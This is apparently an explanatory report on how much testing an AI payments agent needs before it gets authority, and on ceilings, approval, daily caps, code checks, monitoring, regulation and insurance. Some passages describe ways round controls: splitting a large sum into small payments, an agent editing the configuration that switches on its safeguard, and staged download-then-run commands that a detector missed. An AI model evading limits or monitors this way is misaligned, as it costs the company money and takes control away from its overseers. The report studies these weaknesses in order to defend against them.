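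The tester also has to know in advance that opening the wrong record is a step towards failure. A duplicate payment to the right supplier doesn't involve that step, so it would not be counted. *SCARCE* (2026) identifies this need for prior knowledge as a weakness of the classical methods and tries to learn the warning signs from data instead.

### A search that finds nothing

Searching for failures and estimating how often they happen require different tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first exploration and the second estimation. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) separately scores methods for choosing test cases on how well they estimate an agent's success rate and how early they find its failures. The median failure rates in its ten benchmarks ranged from 27% to 77%, so its results are weak evidence about rare failures.

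A search for failures can use information that would bias an estimate of the failure rate unless corrected for. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directs tests towards cases where a failure would do the most damage, which the tester can often judge before the run. For the payables agent, the tester can use the invoice amount. Finding a way to make the agent send $50,000 to the wrong account is useful even if nobody knows how often it would happen, because engineers can fix the fault.

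A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong cases. If testers invent 10,000 difficult invoices and the agent handles them all correctly, they can't use the rule of three to conclude that its live failure rate is below 0.03%, because they don't know how likely they were to pick the invoices on which it fails. For some kinds of invoice, the chance may have been zero.

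The company can draw 5,000 of the 10,000 invoices at random from the live mix and let the testers choose the rest. If all 5,000 random invoices are clean, the failure rate is below 0.06% at 95% confidence, whatever the testers did with the other half. If the testers drew their invoices with known probabilities, the company can use those runs too, by comparing each class's share of live invoices with its number of clean runs.

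## How should test results decide what the agent may do?

A passed test puts an upper bound on the payables agent's failure rate. The company still has to decide how large a payment the agent may make, who can block a payment, and what would cause the agent to lose its permission. Some designers would give an agent more authority as its record grows. Others would cap its authority regardless of its record, or require a person to approve every irreversible payment.

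### Permission earned by track record

Most teams give an agent either full access or read-only access, according to AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a 2026 design from Amazon's cloud business. Full access is risky, and read-only access wastes most of what the agent could do. The design instead widens and narrows an agent's permissions as its performance changes. The best argument for this is that a new model version or an edited prompt can suddenly make a reliable agent unreliable, and permissions that an administrator sets once won't change in response.

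AWS scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list. The second tier lets it write, and the third lets it execute and modify. The top tier, for scores above 90, gives it full access, with review only afterwards. To move up, an agent must stay five points above the next tier's minimum score for the whole 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum.

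The 50-action window is far too short to justify releasing payments. An agent that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 50 actions in a row without a failure, so even a perfect window doesn't exclude that rate. For the payables agent, it would mean 58 bad payments a day. The agent would also complete 50 actions in about 24 minutes of an eight-hour day.

The weighted score is even more lenient. Suppose accuracy is the percentage of correct payments and the agent scores 100 on everything else. Promotion to full access requires a score of 96, which the agent reaches with eight wrong payments out of 50. It would then keep full access until its accuracy fell below 64%. The safety minimum might not prevent this, because a payment can be for the wrong amount without involving a forbidden tool or hostile content.

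AWS offers these numbers as a starting template, and other parts of the design suit payments well. A release test blocks any new version that makes a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial case. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70. An emergency stop denies every tool call, typically within seconds. A short window is also reasonable for noticing that an agent has become worse, since withdrawing a permission should take less evidence than granting one.

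### A ceiling that no record can raise

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that evidence should never raise an agent's maximum authority. Good results suggest that the agent uses its authority competently, but they don't show that it would resist a malicious invoice or that its next version deserves the same trust. The agent also produces much of the evidence, so if completed tasks can raise its limits, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to raise them too.

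In their model, the user fixes a ceiling B, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under the grant. Whatever authority the system proposes at a given moment, the agent receives only the part inside the ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B.

Evidence can raise or lower the active authority, but only a new grant can change the ceiling B. The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action would be within the ceiling. An unchanged agent may also need a new decision, such as when a coding agent moves from editing files to publishing them, or a payables agent moves from drafting payments to releasing them.

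Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling, provided a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly recognises what each one would do. The proof doesn't cover mistakes within the ceiling. With a ceiling of $50,000 per payment and no other limit, the payables agent could still send $50,000 to the wrong supplier many times a day.

A ceiling does supply something that clean runs can't, the fixed maximum loss per run on which the bound on annual losses depends.

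### Approval for every irreversible transfer

Taneja and Weber require a person for the 13 most severe of their 33 classes of action, including deploying software and making irreversible commitments through a user interface. They require this however long the agent's clean record is, because a clean record can make a loss less likely but can't make it recoverable.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that rare, severe failures may require more observations than a company could ever collect. In that case, the company's own record can't justify letting the agent act autonomously, even if every observed result is clean. A company that makes 20 payments a year of $1 million each would need about 150 years to collect 2,995 of them. Jarmak also rejects using evidence from another class of action, since hundreds of clean service restarts don't show whether an agent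 can change passwords safely.

Davidovic and Tourpe favour human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, and a way to halt payments before they become final. They also warn that waiting for approval can increase liquidity risk, the risk of not having cash when payments are due.

The main objection to human approval is the workload. Approving 1,000 payments a day at two minutes each takes 33 hours of staff time, and reviewers under that pressure may approve payments without properly checking them. Taneja and Weber expect operators to switch off a control that constantly interrupts them. In one of their trials, an agent installing software triggered 170 interruptions across 53 installations. Letting ordinary commands run unattended would have removed 145 of them and kept the 25 that involved the most severe classes.

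The company can combine these approaches. It can fix a ceiling first, use test results to decide how much authority to allow below it, and still require approval for payments that are too large or too rare to test. The amount of testing it needs then depends on where it sets the limits.

### How limits reduce the testing

The company's loss budget of $50,000 a year determines the tolerable failure rate, and the rule of three turns that rate into a number of runs. Combining the two gives

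clean runs ≈ 3 × payments per year × loss per failure ÷ loss budget.

Cutting the loss per failure by a factor of ten therefore cuts the test by a factor of ten.

| Loss per failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| $2,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| $200 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $20 | 1% | 299 |

Holding the loss to $200 instead of $2,000 also makes the test about $67,000 cheaper.

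The company could do this with a $200 limit per payment. The limit also removes the need to guess the average loss, provided the agent can't repeat a payment. But the average invoice in the example is $5,000, so staff would still have to release most of the money.

Another way is to hold each payment for a day and catch most of the mistakes before the money leaves. If a check during the delay stops 90% of bad payments, an average loss of $2,000 falls to $200. The company then has to test the check too, because if it actually stopped only 81%, the average loss would be $380 and the agent would need about 5,700 clean runs instead of 2,995.

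A delay helps only if someone or something examines the payment before it leaves. AWS's design records a system's state before each action so that operators can recover from a mistake. They can use that record to repair a ledger entry, but not to recall money already sent to a stranger's account.

An agent can stay within a limit on single payments and still move a large sum through a series of them. For example, 250 payments of $200 add up to $50,000. Taneja and Weber found a similar weakness when they tested their software on disguised versions of dangerous commands. It recognised all 20 that wrapped the command inside another, but none of the three that downloaded a script in one step and ran it in a later one.

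The company can limit losses by capping the total the agent may pay each day. Suppose the agent releases 300 small invoices a day, totaling about $30,000. A daily cap of $40,000 limits the worst day's loss to $40,000 even if every payment fails for the same reason, and this limit doesn't depend on error-free test runs. An hourly cap gives staff time to react before the agent reaches the daily cap. For the full workload of about $5 million a day, an overall cap has to be so high that it offers much less protection, so the company should also cap the daily total for each supplier.

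The agent must not be able to change these limits. AWS enforces its rules in a gateway outside the agent's process. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their software runs on the same machine as the agent, and that the agent could edit the configuration that turns the software on.

### Fixed checks before each payment

Ordinary code can also compare a proposed payment with company records before it goes through. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) tested four such checks on an agent that handled simulated airline customers. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke the rules. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

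| Agent | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 runs of each task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs of each task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs of each task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The checks also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising its chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task from 8% to 26%. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

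Most of the gain came from one check, which blocked cancellations that the airline's rules forbade. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A check on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, but only two of those blocks were correct. A company also needs to test its checks, because a bad one stops legitimate payments.

Correctly blocking a request doesn't guarantee a correct result either. On one task, GPT-4o mini kept repeating the forbidden request instead of looking for a permitted solution. Three tasks became harder for GPT-5.2. In a retail setting where the tools already enforced their own rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when extra checks were added, though the difference could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues also evaluated the airline checks on the same 50 tasks throughout, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

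For the payables agent, code can confirm that the account number matches the supplier file, that the amount matches the invoice, and that nobody has already paid it, but it can't easily decide whether a supplier's explanation for a price increase is reasonable. In the airline study, a check that crashed let the request through, whereas a payment system should block the payment when a check crashes.

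The company should run its acceptance test with the checks switched on and record blocked attempts separately. If it decides beforehand not to count blocked attempts as failures, the agent's permission depends on the checks and should end if anyone removes them.

### A ladder from drafting to releasing payments

The payables agent could gain authority in four steps. At every step, a person handles first payments to new suppliers, changes to bank details and payments above $50,000.

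| What the agent may do | Evidence required | Limit | Demotion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft payments that staff enter | 299 clean runs | No access to the payment tool | Six wrong drafts in a day |
| Submit payments for approval | 2,995 clean runs, and reviewers catch 29 of 29 planted errors | $50,000 per payment | Three failures in a week |
| Release invoices up to $200, with approval for the rest | The same evidence, plus a month of approved live payments within the failure limit | $200 per unapproved payment, $40,000 a day | Three failures in a week, or one attempt to evade a limit |
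| Release invoices up to $5,000 after a one-day hold, with approval for the rest | 29,956 clean runs | $5,000 per supplier per day without approval | Two failures in four weeks, or one attempt to evade a limit |

At the second step, the test puts the agent's failure rate below 0.1%. Catching 29 of 29 planted errors suggests that reviewers catch at least 90% of real ones, if the planted errors are realistic. At most 0.01% of payments would then go out wrong. If each wrong payment loses $2,000 on average, expected losses stay within $50,000 a year. Each test has up to a 5% chance of giving a wrong result, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 10%.

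The third step needs no additional sandbox runs because the payment limit protects small invoices as much as the reviewers did. A failure on a small invoice can cost at most $200. A failure on a larger one costs $2,000 on average, but reviewers stop 90% of those, so the expected loss is also $200. The fourth step removes both protections from invoices between $200 and $5,000, so it needs ten times as many runs. The one-day hold is an extra safeguard at this step, and the company doesn't count it towards the failure rate.

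The demotion rules are based on the expected number of failures. At the second and third steps, an agent at the 0.1% limit averages five failures in a week of 5,000 payments. It has three or more in 88% of weeks, compared with 1.4% for an agent with a tenth of that failure rate. At the fourth step, an agent at the 0.01% limit has two or more failures in 59% of four-week periods, compared with under 2% for an agent with a tenth of that rate. Both calculations assume that failures are independent and that the company notices all of them, including those that reviewers catch.

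Demotion also requires people who can take over the work. If the company has dismissed the clerks who used to handle its invoices, it may hesitate to demote an agent even when the rule requires it.

### Watching the agent after the grant

The company may learn of a failure long after the payment. A supplier who isn't paid will usually complain, but one who is paid twice may not. Jarmak recommends adding late discoveries to the record of the original action, so if the company learns in May that a March payment was wrong, the failure counts against March. Records for the most recent weeks will therefore tend to show fewer failures than occurred.

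A random audit can find some failures sooner. Suppose staff fully check 50 of each day's 1,000 payments. If the agent's failure rate jumps to 1%, they have about a 40% chance of finding a failure on the first day and a 92% chance within a five-day week. By the end of that week, the agent will have made about 50 bad payments. Smaller increases in the failure rate take much longer to find.

AWS also mixes artificial cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic, and checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order. For payments, the company should check the account number and amount as well. Artificial cases can find a sudden fault quickly, but only if someone thought to test for that kind of fault.

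When an agent's safety score falls too low, AWS's system reduces the agent's permissions and restores the last version that worked well. This helps if an update caused the problem, but if suppliers have started sending a new kind of invoice, the old version may fail on it too.

### Testing many permissions at once

Each extra test adds another chance of a false acceptance, so a company that tests 12 permissions should divide its 5% risk among them. If it divides the risk equally, each test gets about 0.42%, and a test for a 0.1% failure rate then needs about 5,480 clean runs instead of 2,995.

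Dividing the risk unequally can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose one permission requires a failure rate below 0.01% and the other 11 require rates below 1%. With equal shares of the risk, the 12 tests take about 60,800 clean runs in total. If the company gives 4% of the risk to the demanding permission and divides the remaining 1% among the others, the total falls to about 39,900. The company has to choose the shares before the tests, or it could move risk towards whichever permission was about to fail.

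The company can avoid this correction if it grants all 12 permissions together or not at all. It then sets one tolerable failure rate and runs one test on a sample of the combined work. But a rarely used permission may appear in only a few runs, so its own failure rate could be high even if the agent passes.

### Acting only on confident cases

An agent can also reduce its failure rate by leaving uncertain cases to people. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of invoices, and the 2% of invoices with the lowest confidence scores contain 90% of those failures. If staff handle that 2%, or 20 invoices a day, the failure rate on the rest drops to about 0.01%.

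*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a way to choose how confident a model must be before it acts. The model answers each question five times, and its confidence is the share of answers that match. The method runs a sequential test on each of 15 confidence thresholds, dividing the error risk among the tests. It then uses the most permissive threshold that has passed. If none has passed, the model doesn't act.

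The method controls failures as a share of the cases on which the model acts. Measuring them as a share of all cases can be misleading. If an agent leaves half of its invoices to staff and fails on 1% of the rest, it fails on only 0.5% of all invoices, but 1% of the payments it makes are wrong.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on specialist questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, including 10,300 rounds in which the models kept learning. It was the only one of the ten methods they compared that met their error guarantee without refusing to act in every setting. The guarantee applies at all times, so operators don't have to wait for a long-run average.

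Payments need a far lower error rate than the paper's main example, in which a hospital accepts errors in up to 5% of released answers. The guarantee also adds an allowance to that limit, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. After 10,000 payments, the allowance would be on the order of 1%, a hundred times the payables agent's tolerable rate. The method also requires finding out promptly whether each action was correct, but a company may not learn of a wrong payment for weeks.

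A confidence score based on agreement between drafts will miss an error that appears in all of them, such as the same wrong supplier. The company can still use such a score, but it should run its acceptance test on the payments the agent would release.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Companies and banks also lack a standard way to describe which tests an agent has passed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes one. A profile describes one deployed agent, including its model, tools and credentials. It specifies how independently the agent works, where it operates, which actions it may take and what controls contain it.

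The draft ranks 12 classes of action, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Moving funds is irreversible, while a trade with a cancellation period is partly reversible. It also classifies agents by how people actually supervise them. If a person formally approves every action but the logs show that they approve them reflexively, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

Hsu and colleagues call for repeated runs and for minimum results, called floors, that the tester sets before the runs. An agent that fails a safety floor can't be issued a profile, however good its average performance. The draft leaves the number of runs to each test plan, and the research agenda lists the right number as an open question.

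One of the draft's example floors requires that the agent attempt no catastrophic action during the run. An agent could meet that floor in 50 runs or in 29,956, but its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. A profile for a payment agent should therefore report the number of independent runs and failures, along with the tolerable failure rate and the confidence level.

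Profiles have three levels of assurance. At the first, the institution only describes the agent. At the second, the institution tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. Each profile lists changes that would invalidate it, and the draft's examples expire after one month even if nothing changes. In another example, a bank's agent investigates payment problems but can't move funds. A new model version suspends the agent's profile until the bank retests the agent.

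### Where supervisors stand

US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left out AI agents. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

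The exclusion appears in the guidance itself, which the OCC (2026) published as Bulletin 2026-13; the Federal Reserve's covering letter doesn't mention AI. The guidance describes generative and agentic AI as new and rapidly changing, and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". It also excludes fixed software rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. So a bank can't look to SR 26-2 for a required number of clean runs, or for a standard for the simple checks around its agent.

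Excluded tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. As of July 9, regulators were still planning to request information about banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a summary by the consultancy CRA.

Singapore's financial regulator has published more specific guidance on controls. Hsu and colleagues describe its July 2026 reference model, in which software checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk limits before each action. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, has told firms to watch for agents that exceed their authority.

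### Escrow and insurance

Testing and limits leave some risk of loss, and the company can pay someone else to bear part of it. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for settling payments when agents do work for customers. Lichtenberg reports that the paper's researchers come from organisations including Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and Columbia University.

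For ordinary work, such as writing a report, the standard has a third party hold the agent's fee in escrow and release it only after confirming that the agent has done the work. If a company's agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account, a refund of the fee covers only a tiny part of the loss.

The standard therefore adds underwriting for work that involves the customer's money. An underwriter assesses the risk, charges a premium and agrees to reimburse specified losses. The agent's provider may also have to post collateral before the agent can use the money. In a simplified simulation, underwriting reduced customers' losses, but the settings that protected customers also affected the underwriter's solvency and the burden on providers. The paper calls for measurements of how often agents fail in realistic use.

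Acceptance tests can supply some of those measurements. If each failure costs $2,000, an underwriter who assumes the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test would expect the payables agent to lose up to $5 million a year after 299 clean runs, $500,000 after 2,995 and $50,000 after 29,956. Going from 2,995 runs to 29,956 costs about $67,000, which could be worth paying if it lowers the premium enough.

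A company's existing insurance may not cover these losses. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that found significant gaps in standard policies for losses related to generative AI. The company should ask whether a policy covers a payment that the agent had permission to make but sent to the wrong supplier, and whether a model update cancels the coverage.

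Failures that affect many customers at once are harder to insure. If 100 companies use the same model and an update causes all their agents to misread invoices, the underwriter may receive 100 claims in the same week, even if the average failure rate is low. With a daily cap of $40,000 at each company, the underwriter could owe up to $4 million for each day the fault continues.
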